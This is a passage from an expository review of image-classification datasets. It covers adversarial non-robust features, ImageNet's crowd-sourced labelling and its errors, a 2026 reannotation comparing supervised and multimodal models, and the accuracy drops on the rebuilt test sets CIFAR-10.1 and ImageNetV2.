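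The small gap between selected and random pixels makes the ImageNet result less surprising than the one for CIFAR-10. A tenth of an ImageNet picture is almost 9,000 pixels, about as many as in a complete 95-by-95 photograph. The random pixels do slightly better when an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's first five choices (85.4% compared with 83.7%). One would expect this if the selection preserves the original network's top answer but loses other information.

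Many of the selected ImageNet pixels lay near the edges of the image, outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the pixels' positions are weak evidence for this because they depend on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster method also tended to select pixels near the edges, while the slower one mostly did not. The exception was ResNet20, where the slower method selected edge pixels because of how the program broke ties.

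### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, changed the pictures instead of masking them to find out why adversarial perturbations, the tiny calculated changes described in connection with MNIST, fool networks so easily. They proposed that the perturbations alter patterns that help to predict the label but that people cannot see. Many researchers had previously treated the networks' vulnerability as a flaw in the networks themselves.

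They define this for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over the dataset is zero. Two averages describe it:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

usefulness under attack = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ

A feature is useful if the first average is positive. It is robust if the second is at least zero, and non-robust if an attacker can push the second below zero. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor robust features.

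The main experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify real pictures:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
3. Change the picture very slightly until the network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like the same dog.
4. Label the changed picture "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
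5. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures, then test it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

When the researchers chose each picture's new class at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for an ordinary network. In a stricter version, they relabelled all the pictures in a class as the same other class, so that every "cat" might be a picture of a dog. A network that learned to recognise the visible object would then call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random relabelling and 64.4% with the stricter version.

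The new network never saw a picture whose visible content matched its label, so it must have learned much of what it knew from the tiny changes. Those changes would have helped with unaltered pictures only if similar patterns occurred there too. This matters for curation because Krizhevsky's students could judge only what they could see. They could remove a cartoon or a mislabelled truck, but they could not notice a faint pattern that happened to be more common in pictures of cats.

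Ilyas and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse experiment, using a network trained to resist perturbations to build a training set that contained mainly the features this network relied on. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way had good accuracy on the normal test set and was also fairly hard to fool. Since only the training images had changed, the training data must be at least partly responsible for how easily networks are fooled.

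### Replies and later evidence

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies to the experiment, Goh (2019) suspected that the small changes also carried faint traces of visible, robust features. He trained a simple model using only such features. It scored 23.5% on the version with random classes, so these features probably explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which is close to the result for ImageNet, not CIFAR-10.) On the version with fixed classes, his model scored 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The 43.7% result on that version is therefore better evidence for invisible patterns, even though it is lower than 63.3%.

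Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no useful patterns. He designed perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others. They fooled a newly trained network less than 2% of the time, compared with 52% to 83% for standard perturbations. He then repeated the fixed-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table shows how often the resulting network gave the true class of an unaltered test picture, and how often it gave the wrong class that training had attached to the visible object.

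| Perturbation | Limit on the change | True class | Class attached to the visible object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | Per pixel value | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard | Whole picture | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | Whole picture | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned almost nothing except the misleading visible object. Even with standard perturbations, whether it learned more from the invisible patterns than from the visible object depended on how he limited the changes. Networks can therefore learn from the invisible patterns, but they do not always rely on them more than on visible objects.

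Nakkiran also showed that label errors can make a network fragile without any invisible pattern in the data. He generated 10,000 pictures, each almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and mislabeled 10% of them. A simple rule can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a ResNet18 that had learned almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on nearly every test picture after a change of 0.01.

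In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that some adversarial examples are simply bugs. Their original claim was only that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing the bugs would not be enough. They also denied having claimed that the dataset alone is responsible, and noted that some types of network might be unable to learn these features.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was copying the old one, which had learned from correctly labelled pictures. Carter and colleagues' selected pixels have a similar problem, because a trained network's answer may also have entered the training data. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed with Wallace's description, but replied that copying would help on unaltered pictures only if the copied features were useful there. This is a good argument that the patterns exist, but the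 experiment does not measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when the visible object and the invisible pattern indicate the same class, as they do in normal pictures.

Later work has not settled the question. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that the features are real predictive patterns. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them, so at least some of what networks respond to may be at least partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues for a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and the features interfere with each other. Interference could explain why a network is easy to fool, but by itself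 it would not explain how a new network trained on misleading pictures correctly classifies 43.7% of the test set.

Nakkiran pointed out that swapping the names of the classes in the fixed-class experiment gives a training set in which every label is correct and every picture looks normal. By his reasoning, an attacker who changed CIFAR-10's training pictures in this way could make a network give a chosen wrong answer 43.7% of the time, classifying cats as birds and dogs as deer. Checking the labels by eye, as Krizhevsky's team did, would not reveal the attack.

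## ImageNet: a thousand classes, web search and crowd workers

Krizhevsky's team could check every CIFAR-10 label because the dataset had only 60,000 pictures. ImageNet, which began at Princeton University, grew to more than 14 million, and its makers paid crowd workers on the internet to check the labels. Most researchers use only the 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs selected for ILSVRC, a yearly competition that started in 2010. They usually mean this part when they say "ImageNet". The photographs average about 400 by 350 pixels, so a network can use details that are invisible in CIFAR-10, such as fur and lettering.

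### From nouns to candidate pictures

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun concepts with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. WordNet is a word database that had also supplied the search terms for Tiny Images. It groups synonyms together and separates the meanings of a word, so a river bank and a financial bank have different entries. It also arranges concepts in a tree, in which a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog.

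The team sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team needed more queries. If WordNet's definition of a concept included the name of a broader concept, they added that name to the query. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type", so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They repeated the searches in other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

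The searches returned over 10,000 candidate images per concept on average, after duplicates were removed. Only about one in ten showed the right thing, according to an earlier estimate of search accuracy. The query also determined the only label an image could receive, so a picture found by searching for "whippet" would either enter the dataset as a whippet or be thrown out.

### Voting on a label

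Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, saw a set of candidate pictures with the concept's definition and a link to Wikipedia. They marked every picture that contained the concept. The team wanted variety, so its instructions encouraged workers to accept pictures with clutter, several objects or a partly hidden object. The students who labeled CIFAR-10, however, had to reject pictures with two equally prominent objects.

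Several workers judged each picture, and the number of votes depended on the concept. For each concept, at least ten workers first voted on each picture in a random sample of the candidates. Deng and colleagues used these votes to calculate how likely a picture was to show the concept, given any set of votes.

| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
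| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

ImageNet's creators then collected votes on each remaining picture until confidence in its label reached a preset level. If that level were 95%, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat.

Combining workers' votes protects well against careless workers, but poorly against a mistake that most workers make. The percentages seem to measure how well a few votes predict what a larger group would decide. If most of that group thinks any sleek brown cat is Burmese, extra votes only make the wrong label look more certain.

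Two early checks put the accuracy of the labels at 99.7%. In the first, an independent group examined pictures from 80 concepts at each level of the tree. In the second, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, found five errors in 1,500 of the competition's test pictures. Both checks started from the existing label, as the original workers had, so they could easily miss the same mistakes.

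### Choosing the thousand classes

The competition's organisers chose 1,000 classes, none of which includes another. In the first year they picked classes at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they added a task that required locating the object, and changed 321 classes. They removed "New Zealand beach", for example, because it is hard to draw a box around a beach. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list stayed the same after that.

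Of the 1,000 classes in ILSVRC, the ImageNet competition, 120 are dog breeds. PASCAL VOC, the earlier competition that inspired it, had a single class for dogs.

The training pictures came from ImageNet, with 732 to 1,300 per class. The organisers collected new pictures by the same method and divided them at random into a validation set of 50,000 and a test set of 100,000. They kept the test labels secret, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set.

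Objects in ILSVRC tend to be large, filling 35.8% of the picture on average, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. The difference is partly due to the class list, since the 537 ILSVRC classes with the smallest objects also average 24.1%.

### Confirming a label and choosing one

A worker checking pictures for "Scotch terrier" never saw the other 999 class names. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) argues that this caused many of the dataset's problems. The list has 24 terrier breeds, and a non-expert who sees a small shaggy dog under the heading "Scotch terrier" has little reason to say no. If the picture also shows a soccer ball, the worker has no way of knowing that "soccer ball" is also one of the classes.

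Tsipras and colleagues tested this with 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class. For every picture they gathered about 14 possible labels, consisting of ImageNet's own label and the top five guesses of ten different models. They then ran two tasks:

1. Annotators saw one label at a time and said whether the picture contained it, as the original workers had done. The share who said yes is the label's selection frequency. If eight of ten annotators accept "whippet" for a picture, for instance, its selection frequency is 0.8. The makers of ImageNetV2, a later attempt to rebuild the test set, introduced this measure.
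2. A new group saw the most accepted labels for a picture side by side. They chose one label for each object and said which object was the main one.

In the first task, nearly 40% of the pictures had another label that annotators accepted at least as often as ImageNet's. Even when annotators saw only one object in a picture, they often accepted several labels for it, sometimes as many as ten. They settled on far fewer when they had to choose. For that 40% of pictures, asking workers to approve a label could not distinguish ImageNet's label from a plausible alternative, so the search engine had in effect chosen the label. This does not mean that 40% of the labels are wrong, because the models had supplied tempting alternatives.

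Some classes were nearly impossible to separate in this way. The list includes both "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", and the pages describing them to the workers overlapped. Models still do well at distinguishing some pairs that confuse people, probably because the two searches returned different pictures. On other pairs, no model that Tsipras and colleagues tested did much better than chance.

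The second task showed that 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was not the one the label named. Models still gave ImageNet's label for such pictures much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random.

One such class is the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. People shown a soldier wearing one tend to pick "military uniform" as the main object, but the label is "pickelhaube", and models usually predict it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models have learned that uniforms are common in pickelhaube pictures but pickelhauben are rare in uniform pictures, so "pickelhaube" is the more likely label when both appear. The model has learned which search probably found the photograph, which is of little use to anyone who wants to know its main object.

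### What 120 dog breeds do to a network

The class list could also affect what a network detects inside a picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a way to measure this for individual units. A unit here is one filter of a convolutional network. They ran networks on a collection called Broden, in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and so on. To find out whether a unit detects dogs, they did the following:

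1. Record the unit's responses across the whole collection and keep only the strongest 0.5%.
2. Mark the areas of each picture where these responses occur.
3. Compare those areas with the areas that people labelled "dog", and divide the overlap by the total area covered by either.

If the result is above 4%, and no other concept scores higher, the unit counts as a dog detector. This threshold is low. Suppose dogs cover 100,000 pixels in the collection and the unit's marked areas cover 50,000, of which 10,000 are on dogs. The score is 10,000 / 140,000, or about 7%, so the unit qualifies even though four-fifths of its strongest responses lie elsewhere. Even so, people who looked at the results for the last convolutional layer of one network accepted 71% of the automatic descriptions, compared with 91% of human-written ones.

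Bau and colleagues trained the same network design on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and coasts, and the version trained on Places developed more detectors for objects and other complex concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that, across several designs, networks trained on Places also detected a larger number of different concepts. This may be because recognising a kitchen involves noticing many kinds of object, whereas recognising a whippet mostly involves looking closely at dogs. Training on ImageNet encourages a network to develop several dog detectors, and the paper found that units detecting the same kind of object can respond to different appearances of it.

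But the comparison may also be unfair to ImageNet. Bau and colleagues warn that the method cannot recognise a concept that Broden does not label. It might count a unit that responds only to whippets as an ordinary dog detector, or not count it.

Many researchers train a network on ImageNet and then continue training it on a smaller dataset for another task, a practice called transfer learning. Some believed this works well because telling similar dog breeds apart forces a network to learn better features. Huh, Agrawal and Efros tested this in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016) by using WordNet's tree to merge the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones, while keeping all the pictures. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on each version and then adapted it to other tasks.

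| Labels used in the first training | Finding objects (PASCAL VOC) | Classifying scenes (SUN) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original classes | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 127 broad classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| No first training | 41.3 | 35.7 |

The first column is mean average precision, a score out of 100 for locating and naming objects, and the second is accuracy in percent. The figures for models with no first training come from other studies. Training on the 127 broad classes gave about 84% of the benefit of ImageNet training on the first task and 79% on the second. Merging the classes less, to 918 or 753, gave slightly better results than the full list on recognising scenes and people's actions.

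Halving the number of pictures to 500 per class also reduced the PASCAL score only slightly, from 58.3 to 57.0, and 250 per class gave 54.6. When Huh and colleagues held the total number of pictures fixed, fewer classes with more pictures in each worked slightly better than the reverse.

So the breed names seem to add little to a network's general usefulness. The network with 127 classes still trained on all the dog pictures, however, so this result doesn't show what would happen without them. That network also learned differences between breeds without breed labels. When Huh and colleagues used its features to classify pictures into the original fine classes by nearest neighbours, accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on those classes. All of this evidence comes from one old network and from tasks that rarely require fine distinctions. Breed labels would presumably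 matter more for an app that identifies dogs.

### The 2026 reannotation

Several groups have relabelled all or part of ImageNet's validation set. Tsipras and colleagues labelled 10,000 pictures, and a 2020 project called ReaL covered the full set. The share of pictures with several valid labels ranges from 11.0% to 21.6% across four of these projects, partly because they covered different pictures.

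A model's score also varies with the set of labels used. EVA-02, a vision transformer that was among the most accurate on the original labels, scores 96.34% on one earlier relabelling and 84.70% on Tsipras and colleagues' labels.

In 2026 a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 pictures. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group trained seven annotators instead of relying on anonymous workers, as the original procedure had. The annotators talked to each other and to the researchers throughout. None was an expert in the subjects of the pictures, though the team included dog enthusiasts and people who knew a lot about cars.

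The annotators worked on groups of related classes, typically about seven at a time. Before labelling anything, they looked through the pictures in each class and wrote a definition that fitted them, because class names often don't match the pictures. For example, "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, oncillas (small wild cats) and tigers, and the class for ears of grain mostly shows corn. The annotators preferred to change a definition rather than lose pictures.

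Next, the annotators drew a box around every immediately noticeable object from an ImageNet class and gave it one or more labels. They had first tried to mark every visible object, but found that the result depended on how far each person zoomed in. Software suggested boxes and classes, but the annotators could ignore them. They could also look up animals on iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked wildlife photographs.

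About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong, 33.3% of the pictures contain several classes, and 3.8% contain none. The published counts show how the 12% breaks down:

- 2,763 pictures (5.5%) have one correct label, which differs from the original.
- 1,387 pictures (2.8%) have several correct labels, none of which is the original.
- 1,886 pictures (3.8%) show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

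This is about 36 times the error rate that Russakovsky and colleagues had found. They had checked test pictures rather than validation pictures, but the organisers had divided the two sets at random, so the difference must come mainly from how the labels were checked. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but almost any quick inspection would miss others. One snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder, an American species that looks nearly identical. The group confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

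The new labels are not final, because annotators are going through the pictures a second time with suggestions from newer models, but Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes. All the annotators have a European background, so they may have misunderstood some objects from other cultures. The project covers only the validation set and does not give an error rate for the training pictures.

### Whether models have learned the labels' habits

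Volkov and colleagues used the new labels to compare three kinds of model. Supervised models, such as EVA-02, learn from ImageNet's own training labels. Vision-language models, such as SigLIP, learn to match web pictures with their captions and classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. Multimodal language models, such as GPT-5.4, take pictures as input and answer in text, which the researchers then match to a class name.

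On the 48,114 pictures that contain at least one ImageNet class, the new labels raise GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.54% to 77.64%, but EVA-02's only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Some increase is almost automatic because a model can now name any of the objects in a picture and be right, so EVA-02 must have lost nearly as much on other pictures as it gained this way.

It lost on the pictures whose old label the annotators rejected. The table gives accuracy according to the new labels.

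| Model | Kind | One class, old label kept | One class, old label rejected | Several classes, old label rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language | 80.92% | 46.11% | 40.16% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language | 78.88% | 45.71% | 44.05% |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language | 77.23% | 45.93% | 42.25% |
| SigLIP | Vision-language | 92.86% | 43.68% | 37.06% |
| SigLIP2-g | Vision-language | 94.23% | 42.60% | 35.26% |
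| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 93.79% | 36.74% | 28.70% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 96.00% | 36.30% | 31.87% |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 96.91% | 35.58% | 29.78% |

EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 16 points on images whose old label was right and trails it by more than 10 on images whose old label was wrong. The natural explanation is that supervised models have learned the dataset's labelling patterns, including the mistakes. If the search for one kind of snake regularly returned pictures of another, the training set would contain the same error, and training would reward a model for repeating it.

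The published figures allow a rough check on this. EVA-02 matches the old label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 pictures. On the pictures whose old label the annotators kept, it gives an accepted answer about 42,570 times, so it matches the old label at most that many times. At least 1,370 or so matches must then come from the 4,150 pictures whose old label was rejected, which means EVA-02 repeats the rejected label on at least about a third of them.

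That is far too many to be random with 1,000 classes to choose from, but some could be ordinary confusion. A model that cannot tell a sidewinder from a horned viper will sometimes choose the wrong one even if it learned nothing from bad labels.

Labels seem to matter even when a network learns its features without them, as DINOv3 did. Volkov and colleagues used DINOv3 to classify each picture by comparing it with the most similar labelled ones. It scored 35.87% on the single-class pictures with a rejected label, about the same as the supervised models. Its errors may have come from the labels of the pictures used for comparison.

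The annotators saw suggestions from a vision-language model, and later from multimodal language models, which could have pulled the new labels towards those models' answers. The older relabellings provide a check, since the people who made them in 2020 had no help from multimodal language models. Tsipras and colleagues took their candidate labels partly from image classifiers, which should have favoured models like EVA-02. Yet on the single-class pictures where their annotators rejected the original label, GPT-5.4 scores 29.31% and EVA-02 scores 16.43%.

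However, when Volkov and colleagues scored the same pictures with their own labels, EVA-02 rose to 76.74% and GPT-5.4 to 58.39%. Many of the labels rejected in 2020 were apparently right, and EVA-02 had lost points for agreeing with them. Some of ReImageNet's rejections could also be mistaken, which would make supervised models look worse than they are. ReImageNet's annotators had better definitions and more time, so such mistakes are less likely to explain the whole gap.

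Pictures with several objects allow a test that does not depend on rejected labels. In 323 of these, the annotators marked one or more objects, all from the same class, as the first thing a person would notice. Gemma 4 named that class 82.04% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.57%, compared with 74.30% for EVA-02 and 63.16% for EfficientNetV2. This fits the pickelhaube example, in which models name the object that matches the ImageNet label instead of the one people notice. But Qwen3-VL scored only 67.80%, so the pattern does not hold for every model, and 323 pictures is a small sample.

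Supervised models have probably learned some of ImageNet's biases, but the evidence does not establish how much of their accuracy depends on those biases.

The annotators also recorded how an object appears. In 284 single-class pictures, recognising the object requires reading text. GPT-5.4 is more accurate on these than on single-class pictures overall (87.32% compared with 77.86%), while EfficientNetV2 is less accurate (82.04% compared with 88.78%). Volkov and colleagues attribute this to training that links pictures with language, although EVA-02 also improves, by almost four points. Every model does worse on 410 pictures of toys, drawings and other imitations. EfficientNetV2's accuracy falls by 9.8 points and GPT-5.4's by only 2.3, but EfficientNetV2 is still more accurate.

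### Objects cut out of their pictures

The boxes made it possible to test models on single objects. Volkov and colleagues cut out all 96,051 marked objects, each of which took up a third of its picture on average. They also made 38,628 larger crops by extending a box as far as possible without touching another box. These crops contain only one marked object but cover 82% of the picture on average.

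| Model | Whole picture | Largest object only | Every object | Extended crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.41% | 69.76% | 59.68% | 65.78% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.00% | 82.21% | 71.41% | 78.87% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.31% | 79.57% | 63.74% | 76.67% |
| EVA-02 | 91.43% | 80.64% | 57.95% | 77.81% |

EVA-02 loses 33.5 points when it has to classify every object separately, and falls below Gemma 4. Volkov and colleagues think this is probably because supervised models train on full pictures rather than small, tightly cropped objects, while multimodal language models train on more varied data. They also attribute the loss to removing the surrounding scene.

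The surroundings probably matter, but this experiment changes several things at once. On a whole picture, a model can name whichever object it finds easiest. In the "every object" test, it must also name the sock and the car wheel in the corner, enlarged from a small patch of the photograph. When only the largest object counts, EVA-02 loses 10.8 points, about a third of its loss in the "every object" test. The extended crops restore some of the scene, but they may also be easier because they leave out every object whose box overlaps another. Gemma 4 was the only multimodal language model in the crop tests, so its results are weak evidence about such models in general.

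### Errors in the test sets built from ImageNet

Many other test sets use ImageNet's class list with new pictures. Relabelling them all would take years, so Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors using two models whose mistakes have little in common, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g. When both models predict the same class and the label differs, the label is suspect.

The two models are sometimes wrong together, so the researchers first measured how often this happens on ImageNet, using the new labels as the truth. Of the pictures on which the models agree, they are wrong on 4.74%. In ImageNetV2 the models agree on 6,801 pictures and contradict the label on 11.15% of them. The excess is then attributed to bad labels:

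(11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801 ≈ 436 pictures

| Test set | Agreed answers that contradict its labels | Same measure on ImageNet | Estimated minimum of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 of 7,500 |
| ImageNet-R | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 of 30,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 of 50,889 |
| ObjectNet | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 of 18,574 |
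| CounterAnimal | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 of 13,334 |

The ImageNet figure varies because the researchers counted only the classes that each test set uses. They call the last column a lower bound, since it misses any wrong label that at least one model repeats.

The estimate is a lower bound only if the two models are both wrong on the same picture equally often in the two sets, which is doubtful for some of these datasets. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they had fooled a classifier, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Two models could easily share more mistakes on such pictures, and the method would count the extra mistakes as bad labels. The assumption is most plausible for ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to follow ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could.

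## Rebuilding the test sets: CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and LAIONet

If a test score measures more than performance on one particular set of pictures, a model should score about the same on new pictures gathered in the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) tested this by repeating the collection process for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every model they tried did worse on the new pictures. A second group later traced much of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues had chosen the pictures.

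### Repeating the two collections

CIFAR-10's source, Tiny Images, was still available at the time and contained an exact copy of every CIFAR-10 picture, so the researchers could look up the search term that had found each one. They kept the 25 most common terms for each class, which account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10. The exact terms matter because they are often odd. The most common one for "airplane" is "stealth bomber", so a test set full of airliners would have looked quite different.

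One researcher then played the part of the students who had labelled CIFAR-10. For each search term, this researcher looked through the existing CIFAR-10 pictures, then picked similar ones from the rest of Tiny Images, following the original instructions. A second researcher played Krizhevsky's team and threw out anything unclear. They built CIFAR-10.1 by drawing 2,000 pictures from about 9,000 candidates, giving each search term the same share as in CIFAR-10, and removing near-duplicates.

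For ImageNet, the researchers modelled their new test set on the validation set, whose pictures come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The training pictures came from several search engines. The researchers searched Flickr mainly for photographs uploaded in the year after the competition data were released in July 2012, since ImageNet might have used up the best pictures from the original period. They sorted the results by upload date rather than relevance, because Flickr's relevance ranking may depend on models trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models already recognise.

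This gave 208,145 candidates. Mechanical Turk workers reviewed them in grids of 48 pictures, with nearly the same instructions as ImageNet's original workers. At least ten workers judged each picture, and a candidate's selection frequency was the share who accepted it. Each grid included at least three pictures of the same class from the original validation set, so the researchers also measured how often the same workers accepted the original pictures.

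ImageNet's creators had not published how much annotator agreement they required for each class, so Recht and colleagues sorted each class's validation pictures into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If half of a class's old pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, five of the ten new ones had to as well.

Finally, they looked at all 10,000 pictures beside examples from the original set and replaced unsuitable ones, repeating this until they had no more changes to make. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, which are rarer in ImageNet, so they replaced some. This review raised the accuracy of a ResNet by about four points, so it cannot have caused the drop that followed. It probably missed some wrong labels, as Volkov and colleagues' later estimate suggests. The researchers ran no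 models on either new test set until they had finished it. The new ImageNet test set is called ImageNetV2.

### The drop

| Model | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (the best) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Random features (the weakest) | CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
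| PNASNet (the best) | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| MobileNet | ImageNet | 71.0% | 57.4% | 13.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The 34 models tested on CIFAR-10 lost between 3 and 15 percentage points of accuracy. The convolutional networks tested on ImageNet lost between 10.3 and 13.6, which Recht and colleagues round to "11% to 14%". When they also counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the model's first five choices, the best network fell from 96% to 90%. The winners of the 2013 and 2014 competitions had scored 89% and 93% on the original pictures, so the drop equals about five years of progress.

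The order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the top four stayed exactly where they were.

### Three ways to lose accuracy

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let A be the accuracy a model would have on an unlimited supply of pictures from the original collection process, and B its accuracy on an unlimited supply from the new one. Then:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

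The first part, the adaptivity gap, measures adaptive overfitting to the old test set. The second, the distribution gap, comes from any systematic difference between the two processes, such as stricter workers or newer cameras. The third, the generalisation gap, comes from chance variation in which pictures entered the new set.

The drops in accuracy on the new test sets are too large to be due to chance. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so its 95% margin of error is at most one percentage point either way, and its 99.99% margin is about two. CIFAR-10.1 is smaller, but its 95% margin is still only a little over one point for a typical network.

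The other two parts are harder to separate because nobody can measure A directly. For a single model, an 11-point drop could be all overfitting or all distribution shift. The researchers therefore compared many models, old and new.

### What the slope shows

Plotted against each other, the old and new scores fall close to a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

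ResNet-152, for instance, scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet images. The line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new ones, and the model scored 67.0%.

The slope matters because later models have been tuned more on the same test set. Suppose one model scores 70% on the old pictures and a later one scores 80%, but half of the improvement comes from tuning to those particular pictures. On new pictures the later model would lead by only about five points, and the line through the two would have a slope of 0.5. If all of the improvement came from such tuning, scores on the new pictures wouldn't rise at all. Recht and colleagues found instead that leads grow on the new pictures. A ten-point lead becomes about 11 points on ImageNet and almost 17 on CIFAR-10.

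This is good evidence, but a slope above 1 does not mean there was no overfitting at all, because harder pictures can produce such a slope by themselves. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of their own. Each picture has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

accuracy = Φ((skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + variance of difficulty))

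Raising the average difficulty shifts every network by the same amount inside the brackets, but not in percentage points. A network near 100% accuracy loses much less than one near 80%, because it is in the thin tail of the curve. The best networks had similar scores near 100% on the old test, and their scores are further apart on the harder pictures.

This model can estimate how the networks would have scored if the new pictures were simply harder. If the shift is set so that the best CIFAR-10 model falls from 98.4% to 95.5%, ResNet-110 should score about 85.7% and the weakest model about 70%. They scored 85.2% and 67.9%. Relative to the older models, the newest ones therefore did at least as well as a uniform increase in difficulty would predict, which suggests that overfitting grew little, if at all, over time. On ImageNet, the same calculation predicts about 42% for AlexNet, which scored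 44.0%, so the best network lost slightly more than expected relative to AlexNet. That could be due to overfitting, or the new pictures could vary more in difficulty. Recht and colleagues do not claim that their bell-curve model is the true explanation, so differences this small deserve little weight.

The slope also cannot reveal overfitting that affects all models equally. If any tuning at all lowers every model's score on the new test set by roughly the same number of points, the line shifts down but keeps its slope. Recht and colleagues say that ruling this out would probably require a second test set drawn from the original collection and kept hidden for years. Neither CIFAR-10 nor ImageNet has one. The recovered MNIST digits come close for that dataset, and error rates on them rose by at most 0.41 points.

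Another of their experiments bears on the same point, though they give it little emphasis. They cut the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts, then held out one part at a time as a test set and trained on the other four plus the official test pictures. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out parts, compared with 93.6% on the official test set and 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. A similar experiment with ResNet-50 on ImageNet also found almost no difference. If researchers had tuned their designs to the peculiarities of the official test pictures, these networks should have done worse on other pictures from the same collection. The check is imperfect because researchers also choose designs that fit the training pictures well, but it suggests that even a constant loss of accuracy from tuning is small.

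One possible reason so much reuse did so little harm is that researchers mostly pay attention to clear improvements, which limits how much they can learn about the particular test pictures. Another is that the networks people actually train are so alike that few of them could have a test score much higher than their true accuracy. The experiments do not favour either explanation.

### Looking for the difference between old and new pictures

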